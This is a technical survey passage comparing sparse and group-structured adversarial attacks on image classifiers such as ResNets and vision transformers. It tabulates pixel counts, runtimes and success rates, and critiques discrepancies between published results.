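| Attack | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, hardest | ResNet-152, untargeted | ResNet-152, hardest | Transformer, untargeted | Transformer, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 7 / 21 | 22 / 65 | 393 / 1,179 | 2,496 / 7,478 | 170 / 509 | 2,966 / 8,883 |
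| GSA-SCAD | 15 / 21 | 38 / 51 | 503 / 548 | 1,338 / 1,532 | 142 / 165 | 520 / 631 |
| ATOS, features | 10 / 14 | 25 / 35 | 131 / 141 | 596 / 691 | 283 / 371 | 705 / 899 |
| ATOS, pixels | 6 / 18 | 16 / 47 | 98 / 256 | 396 / 1,160 | 211 / 605 | 501 / 1,475 |

The best attack depends on whether the tester counts changed pixels or changed features. On both convolutional networks, the pixel version of ATOS changes the fewest pixels and the feature version changes the fewest features. On CIFAR-10, PGD₀ and GSA-SCAD both change 21 features in untargeted attacks, but PGD₀ changes them across 7 pixels and GSA-SCAD across 15.

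The results also depend on the network. On the transformer, GSA-SCAD changes the fewest features in both settings and the fewest pixels in untargeted attacks. In those untargeted attacks, PGD₀ also changes fewer pixels than either version of ATOS, with 100% success. Heshmati and colleagues write that the pixel version of ATOS consistently changes the fewest pixels, with an exception on ResNet-152, but their table shows no exception on ResNet-152 and two in the untargeted transformer results.

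Runtimes were almost equal on CIFAR-10, at 0.02 to 0.03 seconds per image. For untargeted attacks on ResNet-152, PGD₀ took 3.2 seconds, ATOS 5.5 and GSA-SCAD 17.6. The attacks ranked in the same order of speed on the transformer.

In a further test with small changes, the pixel version of ATOS changed the fewest pixels in five of six settings. For example, it changed 739 pixels in untargeted attacks on ResNet-152, compared with 851 for GSA-SCAD and 1,497 for PGD₀. The largest change in each image averaged about 0.02 for all three. But ATOS could go up to 0.04 on difficult images, while the other two stayed close to 0.02 on every image.

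Three of the researchers who developed GSA also worked on ATOS, so they probably knew how to tune GSA. The ATOS paper reports a careful search over settings for the other attacks too. But its tests on individual pixels include no greedy attack, so they only compare optimisation-based attacks with each other.

### Current results: a sparse attack that starts dense

*Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack* (Lin, Lou and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower counts of changed features than the ImageNet figures in most earlier papers. The attack starts from a dense perturbation built up in small gradient steps and gives every feature a weight. It then removes features by minimising the classification loss plus the number of positive weights, using a narrow bell curve in place of that number's missing derivative. It can change each feature by at most the feature's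 distance to the nearer end of the colour range, so a feature at 0.2 can change by at most 0.2.

The table gives the average number of changed features at 100% success, using ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and VGG-16 for ImageNet. The times are for ImageNet. BruSLeAttack is a recent black-box attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNet, untargeted | ImageNet, targeted | Seconds on VGG-16 |
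|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues' attack | 44 | 69 | 57 | 136 | 4.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner l0 | 52 | 102 | 424 | 5,132 | 20.8 |
| SparseFool | 76 | – | 234 | – | – |
| BruSLeAttack | 93 | 148 | 164 | 678 | 87.2 |
| FMN | 106 | 183 | 632 | 1,087 | – |
| Sparse-RS | 167 | 244 | 758 | 1,293 | 69.0 |

The new attack was also the strongest in all five tests on adversarially trained models. On the ImageNet model, it succeeded on 72.1% of images, compared with 67.8% for the Carlini–Wagner attack, 58.7% for the homotopy attack and 24.9% for GreedyFool.

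Lin and colleagues leave some of the most relevant competing attacks out of their comparison. GreedyFool and the homotopy attack are missing from the sparsity results, and SparseFool, GreedyFool and FMN are missing from the timings. SparseFool and GreedyFool are among the faster attacks in earlier papers, so the claim that the new attack is the fastest holds only among the attacks they timed.

### Checking the papers against each other

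Césaire and colleagues had tested several of the same attacks on the same two architectures, ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and VGG-16 for ImageNet. The weights and images may differ, but the tests are similar enough to reveal large discrepancies. These are the average numbers of changed features in untargeted attacks:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, Césaire et al. | CIFAR-10, Lin et al. | ImageNet, Césaire et al. | ImageNet, Lin et al. |
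|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | 30 | 167 | 205 | 758 |
| SparseFool | 36 | 76 | 216 | 234 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 8 | – | 39 | – |
| VFGA | 17 | – | 78 | – |
| GreedyFool | – | – | 66 | – |
| Lin and colleagues' attack | – | 44 | – | 57 |

The SparseFool results on ImageNet agree well, but Lin and colleagues report almost four times as many changes for Sparse-RS. A high average for Sparse-RS mainly reflects a large budget. The older Brendel–Bethge attack also changed fewer features than the new attack on both datasets, and VFGA did so on CIFAR-10. The new attack may therefore not be the sparsest available, even if it is sparser than every other attack in its own table.

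GreedyFool's reported success rates differ even more between papers. Lin and colleagues report that it succeeded on only 19.2% of images on VGG-19 and 9.4% on ResNet-101, with full access to both networks. Four other papers report 100% success, but on other networks. Similarly, on robust CIFAR-10 models, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 52.8% of images in Lin and colleagues' tests and 100% in Fan and colleagues', although both models had the same kind of adversarial training with a limit of 8/255. Differences in budgets or stopping rules seem a more likely cause than differences between the networks.

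These discrepancies mostly affect the older attacks. The new attack's successes are real even if the testers ran the other attacks badly. But its lower count is weak evidence that an older attack couldn't have found an equally sparse perturbation, because researchers have more reason to improve their own attack than the ones they compare it with.

Researchers presenting a new attack sometimes can't run an older one properly. Li and colleagues found that SAPF's official code didn't converge on ImageNet, so they copied its results from the original paper. Croce and Hein had neither the code nor the models for LocSearchAdv, an earlier black-box attack, and also copied its results. Copied results come from different images and often a different model, so small differences from them mean little.

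A large number of attacks can also make a test seem to provide more evidence than it does. Zhu and colleagues ran 900 targeted attacks on ImageNet, but used only 100 images. An image that is easy to attack towards one class may be easy to attack towards others, so the 900 results aren't independent.

Most of these tables give only averages or success rates, so readers can't run paired tests on them. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports paired tests and also shows six example images for a robust ImageNet model. GRS succeeded on all six with 50 pixels, while Sparse-RS and the projected version of sPGD failed on all six. These examples show that GRS can succeed where both other attacks fail, but the counts over the full test set are needed to tell how often that happens.

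## Attacks on groups of pixels and how they compare

An attack with a pixel budget can change pixels anywhere in the image. Group attacks instead favour changes that lie close together, by penalising or limiting the number of small regions changed. Nearly all group attacks are optimisation-based.

### Why favour connected regions

Some real disturbances cover a single patch of the image, such as a sticker on a road sign (an example from Zhong and Liu), so a test with 20 isolated pixels is a poor substitute for them. Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2021), in *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method*, add that most defences target perturbations with a small l1, l2 or l-infinity norm and may fail against perturbations with other structures.

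Connected changes can also be easier to interpret than scattered ones, which rarely correspond to a part of the object. In one example from *Structured Adversarial Attack*, which introduced StrAttack, changes concentrated on a goose's head made the model label the picture "sorrel", a kind of horse.

Location may also matter when an attacker reuses a perturbation on another model. Ming, Ren and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training* that sparse attacks transfer less well if they ignore where the changes fall. StrAttack provides modest evidence, as its perturbations put the target class among the top five labels of six other ImageNet networks in 25–28% of cases, compared with 15–25% for the dense Carlini–Wagner l2 attack.

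### Counting groups

Divide the image into groups G₁, …, G_m, and let δ_G be the part of the perturbation in group G. The group count is

‖δ‖₂,₀ = the number of groups with ‖δ_G‖₂ ≠ 0

A group counts once, whether the attack changes one of its pixels or all of them. The groups usually come from a square window that slides across the image. They are separate if the window moves by its own width and overlap if it moves by less.

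For example, a 6 × 6 image has 9 separate 2 × 2 windows, or 25 overlapping ones if the window moves one pixel at a time. The table compares three ways to change four pixels that are not at the image's edges.

| Changed pixels | Separate windows touched | Overlapping windows touched |
|---|---|---|
| A 2 × 2 block that fills one separate window | 1 | 9 |
| The same block, moved one pixel up and left | 4 | 9 |
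| Four isolated pixels, each in a different separate window | 4 | 16 |

With separate windows, the moved block counts the same as four isolated pixels. With overlapping windows, the two get different counts, and the small move doesn't change the block's count. *GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2025) uses overlapping windows because a count over separate windows depends heavily on how the tester divides the image.

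The number of overlapping windows an attack touches can be much larger than the number of pixels it changes. Heshmati and colleagues use 8 × 8 windows that move one pixel at a time, so one changed pixel away from the edges touches 64 of them. The most compact arrangement of N such pixels, a solid square, touches about (√N + 7)² windows.

### StrAttack and the group version of the homotopy attack

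StrAttack minimises

F(x + δ) + γ‖δ‖₂² + τ Σ ‖δ_G‖₂

where F is the misclassification loss and the sum runs over all groups. It also limits the size of each change. The last term is the group lasso, which statisticians use to select whole groups of variables. ADMM handles the group penalty, the squared norm and the limits on separate copies of the perturbation.

The group step multiplies all the changes in a group by the same factor:

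max(0, 1 − t/‖δ_G‖₂)

where t is τ divided by ADMM's penalty for disagreement between the copies. With t = 0.2, a group with changes of 0.1 and 0.5 becomes about 0.06 and 0.30. A group with two changes of 0.1 becomes zero. Ordinary soft thresholding would remove the change of 0.1 in both cases, but here a strong neighbour protects it.

If the groups overlap, StrAttack needs a full copy of the perturbation for every group. Overlap also made the perturbations less sparse. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, StrAttack changed an average of 562 features with overlapping groups and 487 with separate ones. StrAttack therefore uses separate groups by default.

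The group version of the homotopy attack counts groups exactly instead of adding up their norms. It keeps the falling penalty weight λ and the limit on each change, but tests a whole group at once. Let s be the proposed changes and c their values after clipping. The attack keeps c in group G if

‖s_G‖² − ‖c_G − s_G‖² > 2λ/L

and otherwise sets the group to zero. With λ/L = 0.1, a single proposed change of 0.12 contributes only 0.0144 and fails the test. Sixteen such changes in one group contribute 0.23 and pass together, provided that clipping doesn't reduce them.

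This rule favours large groups because every group adds the same penalty regardless of its size. Zhu and colleagues' results fit this. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, their attack changed 502 features in an average of 5.5 out of 80 groups, or about 91 features per group, although the average group has 38. On ImageNet, it changed 7,711 features in 8.7 out of 423 groups. It succeeded on every image, but changed about three times as many features as the version without groups.

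### FWnucl and the nuclear group norm

Kazemi and colleagues' FWnucl attack treats part of the perturbation as a matrix and limits its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row, and the singular values measure the strength of these patterns. Limiting the nuclear norm tends to produce a matrix with few such patterns, much as limiting the l1 norm tends to produce one with few nonzero entries.

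A single pattern can still cover the whole image. According to *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* (2020), an earlier paper on this approach, nuclear-norm attacks change nearly all pixels by 1 to 5 brightness levels out of 255, which looks like a slight blur. The nuclear group norm localises the changes by summing the nuclear norms of separate rectangular regions.

FWnucl uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which avoids projections. At each step, it finds the allowed perturbation s that should lower its objective most according to the gradient. With the nuclear group norm, s is one pattern in one region. The attack then moves part of the way towards it:

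δ ← (1 − a)δ + a·s

where a is between 0 and 1. Unless a = 1, this step only weakens the earlier patterns, so a region that the attack has changed usually stays changed. This helps explain FWnucl's high pixel counts. The norm limit is also fixed in advance, so the attack fails on any image that needs a larger perturbation.

### The two phases of GSE

GSE first selects a region and then optimises the changes within it. In the first phase, it penalises the square root of each change, which gives a proximal step between soft and hard thresholding. Every pixel has its own penalty weight, and the attack updates these weights after each step:

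1. Mark changed pixels with 1 and unchanged pixels with 0.
2. Blur this map, so that pixels near a change get a value M between 0 and 1.
3. Divide the weight of each pixel with M > 0 by 1 + M.
4. Divide the weight of every other pixel by a constant q of at most 1. Sadiku and colleagues use 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 on ImageNet, so these weights rise.

Suppose the weight in the proximal step is 0.1, which removes changes below about 0.32. The threshold falls to 0.25 near the existing region, with M = 0.5, and rises to 0.81 far from it, with q = 0.25. The next step therefore keeps a proposed change of 0.3 beside the region but removes one of 0.8 far away. As a result, the region grows outwards from the first few pixels, somewhat like the support in a greedy attack, although one step can add many pixels.

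After a first phase of 30 steps on CIFAR-10 or 50 on ImageNet, GSE keeps only the pixels whose weight is below its starting value. The second phase uses Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent to minimise the loss plus a multiple of the l2 norm over these pixels. This phase has no sparsity penalty, so the first phase largely determines how many pixels change.

Sadiku and colleagues prove that the second phase is equivalent to ordinary accelerated descent with fewer variables, so it has the same convergence properties. They describe the first phase as a heuristic, and the proof doesn't show that this phase selects a good region.

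In an ablation study on ImageNet, lengthening the first phase from 10 to 100 steps reduced the average number of separate clusters from 16.3 to 4.4 and the number of windows touched from 3,529 to 2,656. The number of changed pixels showed no clear trend, and the attack always succeeded.

### ATOS and overlapping smoothed l0

The group version of ATOS applies the attack's smooth count to whole windows instead of single features. Each window contributes

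1 − exp(−E/(2σ²))

where E is the sum of the squared changes in the window.

With σ = 0.1, a change of 0.1 in an otherwise unchanged window adds 0.39 to the penalty. If the window already has a change of 0.5, the same addition adds less than 0.00001. The attack can therefore extend a region inside windows it has already changed while barely increasing the penalty. An isolated pixel increases the penalty much more because the windows overlap, so it affects many of them. ATOS uses 4 × 4 windows on CIFAR-10, moved one pixel at a time, so a pixel away from the edges lies in 16 windows. On ImageNet, it uses 16 × 16 windows, moved two pixels at a time, so such a pixel lies in 64.

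ATOS starts with a large σ, for which the penalty behaves like a squared l2 norm, and usually halves σ every 200 iterations. Heshmati and colleagues prove that the penalty is convex when σ is large enough. The network's loss is not convex, however, so the attack can end in a poor solution. At the end, ATOS rounds the image to whole brightness levels, which turns tiny changes into exact zeros. If the model then classifies the image correctly, ATOS raises the weight on misclassification and starts again.

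### Sparse-PGD's group mask

For a group attack, Sparse-PGD replaces the mask over pixels with a mask over positions. For 3 × 3 patches on CIFAR-10, there are 900 positions. The attack selects k of them the same way it selects single pixels, and changes every pixel under the patches at those positions. It updates each position's score using the combined gradient of all the pixels its patch covers. Users can also choose rows, columns or shapes such as hearts and letters instead of patches.

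Zhong and Liu define the group count differently, as the smallest number of groups that cover all the changes. Under this definition, a 3 × 3 patch counts as one group, however many windows it touches. Finding the smallest cover is difficult, so Sparse-PGD limits the number of selected patches instead, which can be higher than the group count. For example, if three patches in the same rows cover columns 1–3, 2–4 and 4–6, the first and last already cover all the changes. In a test on CIFAR-10 with fewer than five patches, the number of groups in the smallest cover was on average more than 95% of the number of patches selected.

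The group version of sparse-AutoAttack combines Sparse-PGD with a version of Sparse-RS that applies the same patterns. It therefore includes a black-box random search, whereas the group attacks compared below all use gradients.

### Sparsity and runtime in the GSE tests

Sadiku and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 10,000 images from each dataset. In the table, clusters are connected sets of changed pixels, and groups are overlapping windows that contain a changed pixel. Both counts are averages over successful attacks. Times are in seconds per image, measured in batches of 100.

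| Model | Attack | Success | Pixels | Clusters | Groups | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | GSE | 100% | 41.7 | 1.7 | 177 | 0.13 |
| | StrAttack | 100% | 118 | 7.5 | 428 | 0.97 |
| | FWnucl | 94.6% | 460 | 2.0 | 594 | 0.25 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | GSE | 100% | 1,629 | 8.4 | 3,428 | 3.18 |
| | StrAttack | 100% | 7,265 | 15.3 | 11,693 | 15.2 |
| | FWnucl | 47.4% | 13,760 | 3.8 | 16,345 | 9.93 |
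| ImageNet, transformer | GSE | 100% | 941 | 5.1 | 1,964 | 7.05 |
| | StrAttack | 100% | 3,589 | 10.8 | 8,152 | 33.6 |
| | FWnucl | 57.9% | 7,515 | 5.7 | 9,152 | 26.0 |

GSE was the fastest attack and changed pixels in the fewest groups on all three models. FWnucl had fewer clusters on ResNet-50, but only because it changed a few very large regions. GSE also had a tuning advantage, because the researchers searched for settings that minimised the number of pixels and clusters it changed, but ran StrAttack with the settings from the StrAttack paper.

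Sadiku and colleagues tested the homotopy attack and SAPF on only 100 CIFAR-10 images, one at a time, because the homotopy attack was slow. Both attacks and GSE succeeded every time. In untargeted attacks, GSE changed 42.5 pixels in 2.9 seconds, the homotopy attack 55.3 in 499 seconds and SAPF 87.3 in 250 seconds. In targeted attacks, the pixel counts were almost equal, at 107 for GSE, 113 for the homotopy attack and 109 for SAPF, but GSE affected 301 groups, compared with 394 for the homotopy attack and 346 for SAPF.

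The paper's headline figures are for targeted attacks, where GSE changed 50.9% fewer groups of pixels on CIFAR-10 and 38.4% fewer on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure compares GSE with FWnucl on the transformer, where FWnucl succeeded in only 11.2% of attempts. Compared with StrAttack, which always succeeded, GSE changed 66% fewer groups on the transformer but only 20% fewer on ResNet-50.

GSE's success rate also fell below 100% on a larger CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet. Its targeted attacks succeeded 94.8% of the time on average and 85.2% for the hardest target class, compared with 98.8% and 93.1% for StrAttack.

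GSE's advantage almost disappeared on an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained against l2 attacks. It changed pixels in 20,990 groups, 5% fewer than StrAttack's 22,097. The perturbations were still grouped but hardly sparse, since GSE changed 14,246 pixels on average, more than a quarter of the image, and StrAttack changed 16,163. GSE failed on 1.5% of the images, but counting each failure as a completely changed image would raise its average only to about 14,800 pixels.

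### The October 2025 ATOS results

Heshmati and colleagues compared ATOS with GSE and FWnucl without limiting the size of each change. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average numbers of changed pixels and groups. The hardest target is the class with the lowest confidence.

| Model | Attack | Untargeted | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | FWnucl | 78.9%: 139 / 404 | 14.4%: 182 / 462 |
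| | GSE | 98.6%: 29 / 150 | 98.7%: 75 / 267 |
| | ATOS | 100%: 15 / 146 | 100%: 52 / 259 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | FWnucl | 65.5%: 17,663 / 19,647 | 45.3%: 15,944 / 19,215 |
| | GSE | 98.4%: 558 / 1,392 | 99.6%: 2,953 / 5,830 |
| | ATOS | 100%: 666 / 998 | 100%: 1,957 / 2,261 |
| ImageNet, transformer | FWnucl | 86.1%: 16,734 / 18,956 | 22.5%: 16,197 / 17,586 |
| | GSE | 100%: 374 / 1,107 | 99.7%: 2,325 / 5,113 |
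| | ATOS | 100%: 860 / 860 | 100%: 2,644 / 2,644 |

In untargeted attacks on ResNet-152, ATOS changed 19% more pixels than GSE (666 against 558) but touched 28% fewer groups (998 against 1,392). A solid square of 558 pixels would touch only about 938 groups, which suggests that GSE's changes were spread over several areas. ATOS's changes must have been very compact, because its average is slightly below the 1,076 or so groups that a solid square of 666 pixels would touch. This is possible because perturbations vary in size and pixels near the image's edges lie in fewer groups.

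GSE's lower pixel count in this test is less certain. If the averages exclude failures, GSE's average omits 1.6% of the images. The two attacks would have the same average pixel count if those images needed about 7,300 pixels each.

The ATOS results on the transformer look wrong, because the pixel count equals the group count for both kinds of target. A solid square of 860 pixels would touch about 1,320 windows, so an average of exactly 860 windows over 1,000 images is unlikely. A copying error seems more plausible, and it could be in either column.

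The fastest attack varied by model. In untargeted attacks, ATOS took 0.29 seconds per image on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.42 for GSE. GSE was faster than ATOS on ResNet-152 (5.1 seconds compared with 6.1) and on the transformer (1.4 compared with 3.3).

### Limiting the size of each change

A separate test limited both the number of groups and the largest change. It compared ATOS with StrAttack and, on CIFAR-10 only, with the homotopy attack.

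| CIFAR-10 target | Attack | Success | Pixels | Groups | Largest change | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | StrAttack | 100% | 170 | 477 | 0.053 | 0.16 |
| | Homotopy | 63% | 309 | 374 | 0.029 | 198.9 |
| | ATOS | 100% | 101 | 329 | 0.033 | 0.13 |
| Hardest class | StrAttack | 100% | 301 | 602 | 0.096 | 0.17 |
| | Homotopy | 51% | 160 | 483 | 0.069 | 581.3 |
| | ATOS | 100% | 172 | 470 | 0.069 | 0.13 |

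ATOS clearly beat StrAttack in attacks on groups of pixels. It changed fewer pixels and groups, and made smaller changes. The gap was larger on ImageNet. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-152, ATOS changed 1,342 pixels with an average largest change of 0.026, while StrAttack changed 9,324 pixels with an average largest change of 0.037. StrAttack was faster on the transformer, taking 4.9 seconds to ATOS's 5.7.

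The homotopy attack's 63% success in the ATOS test is compatible with the 100% that Zhu and colleagues reported, because the tests differed in several ways. Zhu and colleagues ran targeted attacks and limited each change to 0.05. Their largest change averaged 0.047 on CIFAR-10, so the attack usually came close to its limit. The average of 0.029 in the ATOS test therefore suggests a limit of about 0.03, which would rule out many perturbations that the original test allowed.

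The stopping rule also affects the success rate. The original algorithm's main loop ends only when the attack succeeds, so any cap on time or iterations would turn some slow successes into failures. In the GSE tests, which used the settings that Zhu and colleagues recommended, the attack took 2.5 times as long as in the untargeted ATOS test and succeeded on all 100 images. The times are only roughly comparable because the hardware and networks differed, but both later papers found that the attack takes minutes per image. Its slowness is therefore better established than its low success rate.

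### The interpretability score

Several of these papers claim that group attacks are more "explainable", and they support this with a score that *Structured Adversarial Attack* introduced. The score uses a saliency map like JSMA's, which rates each feature by how much raising it would favour the target class over the true class. Let B be 1 for features whose rating is above a chosen threshold and 0 for the rest. The interpretability score is

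IS(δ) = ‖B ⊙ δ‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂

If an attack changes one important feature by 0.4 and one unimportant feature by 0.3, the score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A score of 1 means every change falls on an important feature.

The score depends strongly on the threshold. If B marks the top half of the features, changes of equal size at random locations score about √0.5, or 0.71. If B marks the top 10%, they score about 0.32. A score of 0.7 is therefore no better than chance at the first threshold but well above chance at the second.

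In the GSE tests, all the group attacks scored higher than PGD₀ and Sparse-RS, and GSE scored highest. In the later tests with limited changes, ATOS scored higher than StrAttack and about the same as the homotopy attack. StrAttack scored only slightly higher than Carlini–Wagner, as the StrAttack paper acknowledges. The difference was clearer when the researchers replaced the saliency map with a class activation map, which roughly shows the regions that support a class. StrAttack then averaged 0.77 over 500 ImageNet examples, while Carlini–Wagner averaged 0.65.

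A high score means that the changes fall where the model's gradients at the original image are large in the right directions. This is partly circular, because these attacks use gradients to choose their changes. An attack that followed the saliency map would score close to 1, even if it needed far more pixels than another attack. A low score doesn't prove that the chosen pixels are unimportant, because gradients at the original image can poorly predict the effect of large changes.

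The score also doesn't measure whether people would find the region meaningful. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a photograph labelled "killer whale", the perturbation and the class activation map both fell on the animal's trainer rather than the whale. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to associate trainers with killer whales. The overlap is useful for finding such shortcuts.

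Heshmati and colleagues found that perturbations on standard networks fell only partly on the object, and concluded that the perturbations reflect how the model processes the image more than what a person would notice. On two robust ImageNet networks, ATOS produced changes that looked more like features of the new class. The researchers present these altered images as counterfactual explanations, which show what would have changed the model's answer. The published examples cover only two photographs, so they illustrate the idea but don't show how often it works.

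## Benchmarks of minimum-norm attacks on shared models

Two studies ran many minimum-norm attacks on the same models under common limits: the paper that introduced σ-zero, an attack that uses a smooth approximation of the l0 norm, and *AttackBench*, a public benchmark of gradient-based attacks. Both rank σ-zero first for sparsity, but VFGA is the only greedy attack in either ranking.

### The σ-zero study

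Cinà and colleagues (ICLR 2025) compared their σ-zero attack with 11 others on 22 models, of which two were trained on MNIST, 12 on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet. An earlier version of the paper covered 18 models. The researchers used the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets and 1,000 ImageNet images. They ran each attack with its default settings for at most 1,000 iterations on an A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory.

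The next three tables give counts of features, not pixels. "Passes" means forward plus backward passes per image. The Brendel–Bethge attack appears twice, once searching for its own misclassified starting image and once starting from a different image in the dataset.

Both MNIST models are adversarially trained, so there is no standard model to compare them with. Each cell gives the two models' results in the same order.

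| MNIST | Success at 24 features | Success at 50 | Median features | Seconds per image | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 83.8% / 98.0% | 100% / 100% | 16 / 9 | 0.31 / 0.31 | 2,000 / 2,000 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 71.2% / 56.5% | 97.9% / 91.6% | 18 / 18 | 0.90 / 0.74 | 2,990 / 3,710 |
| Brendel–Bethge, dataset start | 67.1% / 29.2% | 91.2% / 40.9% | 19 / 89 | 0.77 / 0.71 | 2,010 / 2,010 |
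| FMN | 35.9% / 50.7% | 93.7% / 91.8% | 29 / 24 | 0.21 / 0.22 | 2,000 / 2,000 |
| VFGA | 43.6% / 5.0% | 82.4% / 39.3% | 27 / 57 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 770 / 1,330 |
| PDPGD | 26.8% / 16.9% | 74.1% / 66.3% | 38 / 42 | 0.23 / 0.23 | 2,000 / 2,000 |
| EAD | 3.8% / 2.1% | 53.7% / 55.6% | 49 / 48 | 0.47 / 0.50 | 6,280 / 6,730 |
| SparseFool | 6.7% / 1.0% | 6.8% / 1.2% | 469 / 463 | 1.07 / 2.87 | 180 / 860 |

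VFGA used 0.21 GB of memory on MNIST, and the other attacks used at most 0.07 GB.

For CIFAR-10, each cell gives the result for a standard WideResNet-28-10, then for a model trained against l-infinity attacks.

| CIFAR-10 | Success at 24 features | Success at 50 | Median features | Seconds per image | Passes | Memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 99.2% / 76.5% | 100% / 95.4% | 5 / 11 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 2,000 / 2,000 | 1.5 / 1.5 |
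| Brendel–Bethge, dataset start | 97.5% / 66.0% | 99.9% / 90.6% | 7 / 16 | 4.57 / 4.68 | 2,010 / 2,010 | 1.6 / 1.6 |
| Brendel–Bethge | 97.4% / 13.3% | 99.8% / 14.2% | 7 / ∞ | 5.81 / 0.63 | 2,760 / 2,050 | 1.5 / 1.5 |
| FMN | 96.0% / 48.9% | 100% / 74.7% | 7 / 26 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 2,000 / 2,000 | 1.3 / 1.3 |
| VFGA | 77.3% / 51.1% | 93.4% / 75.4% | 11 / 24 | 0.17 / 0.59 | 320 / 780 | 12.0 / 11.7 |
| PDPGD | 41.7% / 26.8% | 79.0% / 42.5% | 27 / 63 | 0.64 / 0.64 | 2,000 / 2,000 | 1.3 / 1.3 |
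| EAD | 10.9% / 16.3% | 21.3% / 30.4% | 126 / 90 | 2.32 / 1.92 | 6,900 / 5,700 | 1.5 / 1.5 |
| SparseFool | 11.2% / 18.7% | 11.2% / 18.8% | 3,072 / 3,072 | 1.42 / 11.31 | 370 / 1,400 | 1.6 / 1.6 |

On ImageNet, the researchers ran only the most competitive attacks. Each cell gives the result for a standard ResNet-18, then for a model trained against l-infinity attacks.

| ImageNet | Success at 24 features | Success at 50 | Median features | Seconds per image | Passes | Memory, GB |
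|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 82.6% / 76.9% | 95.9% / 87.4% | 5 / 3 | 1.18 / 2.75 | 2,000 / 2,000 | 0.8 / 2.5 |
| Brendel–Bethge, dataset start | 77.5% / 71.0% | 93.2% / 82.3% | 7 / 4 | 231.67 / 182.65 | 2,010 / 2,010 | 0.7 / 2.4 |
| FMN | 62.6% / 57.8% | 81.0% / 67.0% | 12 / 9 | 0.73 / 1.97 | 2,000 / 2,000 | 0.7 / 2.3 |
| VFGA | 57.9% / 54.7% | 72.5% / 63.4% | 14 / 12 | 1.22 / 8.21 | 1,080 / 2,350 | over 40 |
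| EAD | 35.4% / 46.8% | 36.3% / 51.0% | 460 / 42 | 4.13 / 18.10 | 2,690 / 5,450 | 0.5 / 1.4 |

Brendel–Bethge came close to σ-zero's sparsity on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when it started from a dataset image, but it took 66 to 196 times as long on the two ImageNet models. Both attacks used almost the same number of passes, so the extra time went on the small optimisation problem that Brendel–Bethge solves at each step.

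FMN, PDPGD and VFGA were fast but produced less sparse perturbations than σ-zero. On the robust CIFAR-10 model, all three took about 0.6 seconds, slightly less than σ-zero, but they changed a median of 24 to 63 features, compared with 11 for σ-zero. VFGA was the fastest attack on MNIST and on the standard CIFAR-10 model because it stops at the first error, but its 20 candidates per step take a lot of memory. On ImageNet it exceeded the processor's 40 GB, and the researchers had to rerun it in smaller batches, which lengthened its runtime.

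The results of the Brendel–Bethge attack depend heavily on the starting image. When the attack searched for its own starting image on the robust CIFAR-10 model, it succeeded on only 14.7% of images. That figure includes the 10.3% of images that the model already misclassified, which the study counts as successes with no changes. On the second MNIST model, starting from a dataset image gave worse results, with a median of 89 features changed, compared with 18 when the attack found its own starting image.

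This way of counting also distorts the medians. σ-zero's median was 3 on the robust ImageNet model and 5 on the standard one, although its success rate at 50 features was lower on the robust model. The robust model has a clean accuracy of 62.6%, so more than a third of its images probably entered the median as zeros. On two other robust ImageNet models, every attack had a median of zero.

σ-zero's lead in sparsity partly depends on the length of the run. With only 100 iterations, its median on the robust CIFAR-10 model rose from 11 to 16, and that of Brendel–Bethge from a dataset start rose from 16 to 18. On several other CIFAR-10 models, Brendel–Bethge was then slightly sparser than σ-zero, though still slower. FMN had trouble with the shorter run and failed on 19% of the images for the robust model.

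### Tests at a fixed number of features

Cinà and colleagues also compared σ-zero with attacks designed for a fixed budget. They stopped σ-zero as soon as it found an error within the budget. The table gives success rates after 1,000 iterations, or 2,000 for Sparse-RS.

| Model | Features | σ-zero | sPGD, projected | sPGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | PGD₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, second robust model | 24 | 98.1% | 67.9% | 62.3% | 98.9% | 61.9% |
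| CIFAR-10, standard | 24 | 99.2% | 99.8% | 97.8% | 99.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity-robust | 24 | 77.1% | 66.4% | 66.3% | 72.5% | 38.2% |
| CIFAR-10, l1-robust | 24 | 38.7% | 31.8% | 36.2% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| CIFAR-10, l1-robust | 100 | 98.5% | 93.2% | 98.1% | 63.3% | 67.5% |
| ImageNet, standard | 100 | 99.7% | 95.4% | 93.6% | 89.3% | – |
| ImageNet, l-infinity-robust | 100 | 94.7% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 81.1% | – |

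The paper reports that σ-zero won in 17 of 18 configurations, with one CIFAR-10 model as the only exception. Its tables contain more exceptions, including the first two rows above, where Sparse-RS was slightly ahead at 24 features.

Sparse-RS did best at small budgets and fell behind at larger ones. Running both attacks for five times as many iterations helped Sparse-RS more than σ-zero. On the l-infinity-robust CIFAR-10 model, Sparse-RS then succeeded on 82.9% of images at 24 features, compared with 80.9% for σ-zero. At 100 features σ-zero was still ahead, at nearly 100% compared with 98.7%. On the l-infinity-robust ImageNet model, the longer run raised Sparse-RS only to 85.1% at 100 features, below σ-zero's 94.6%.

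### Models on which σ-zero's default settings fail

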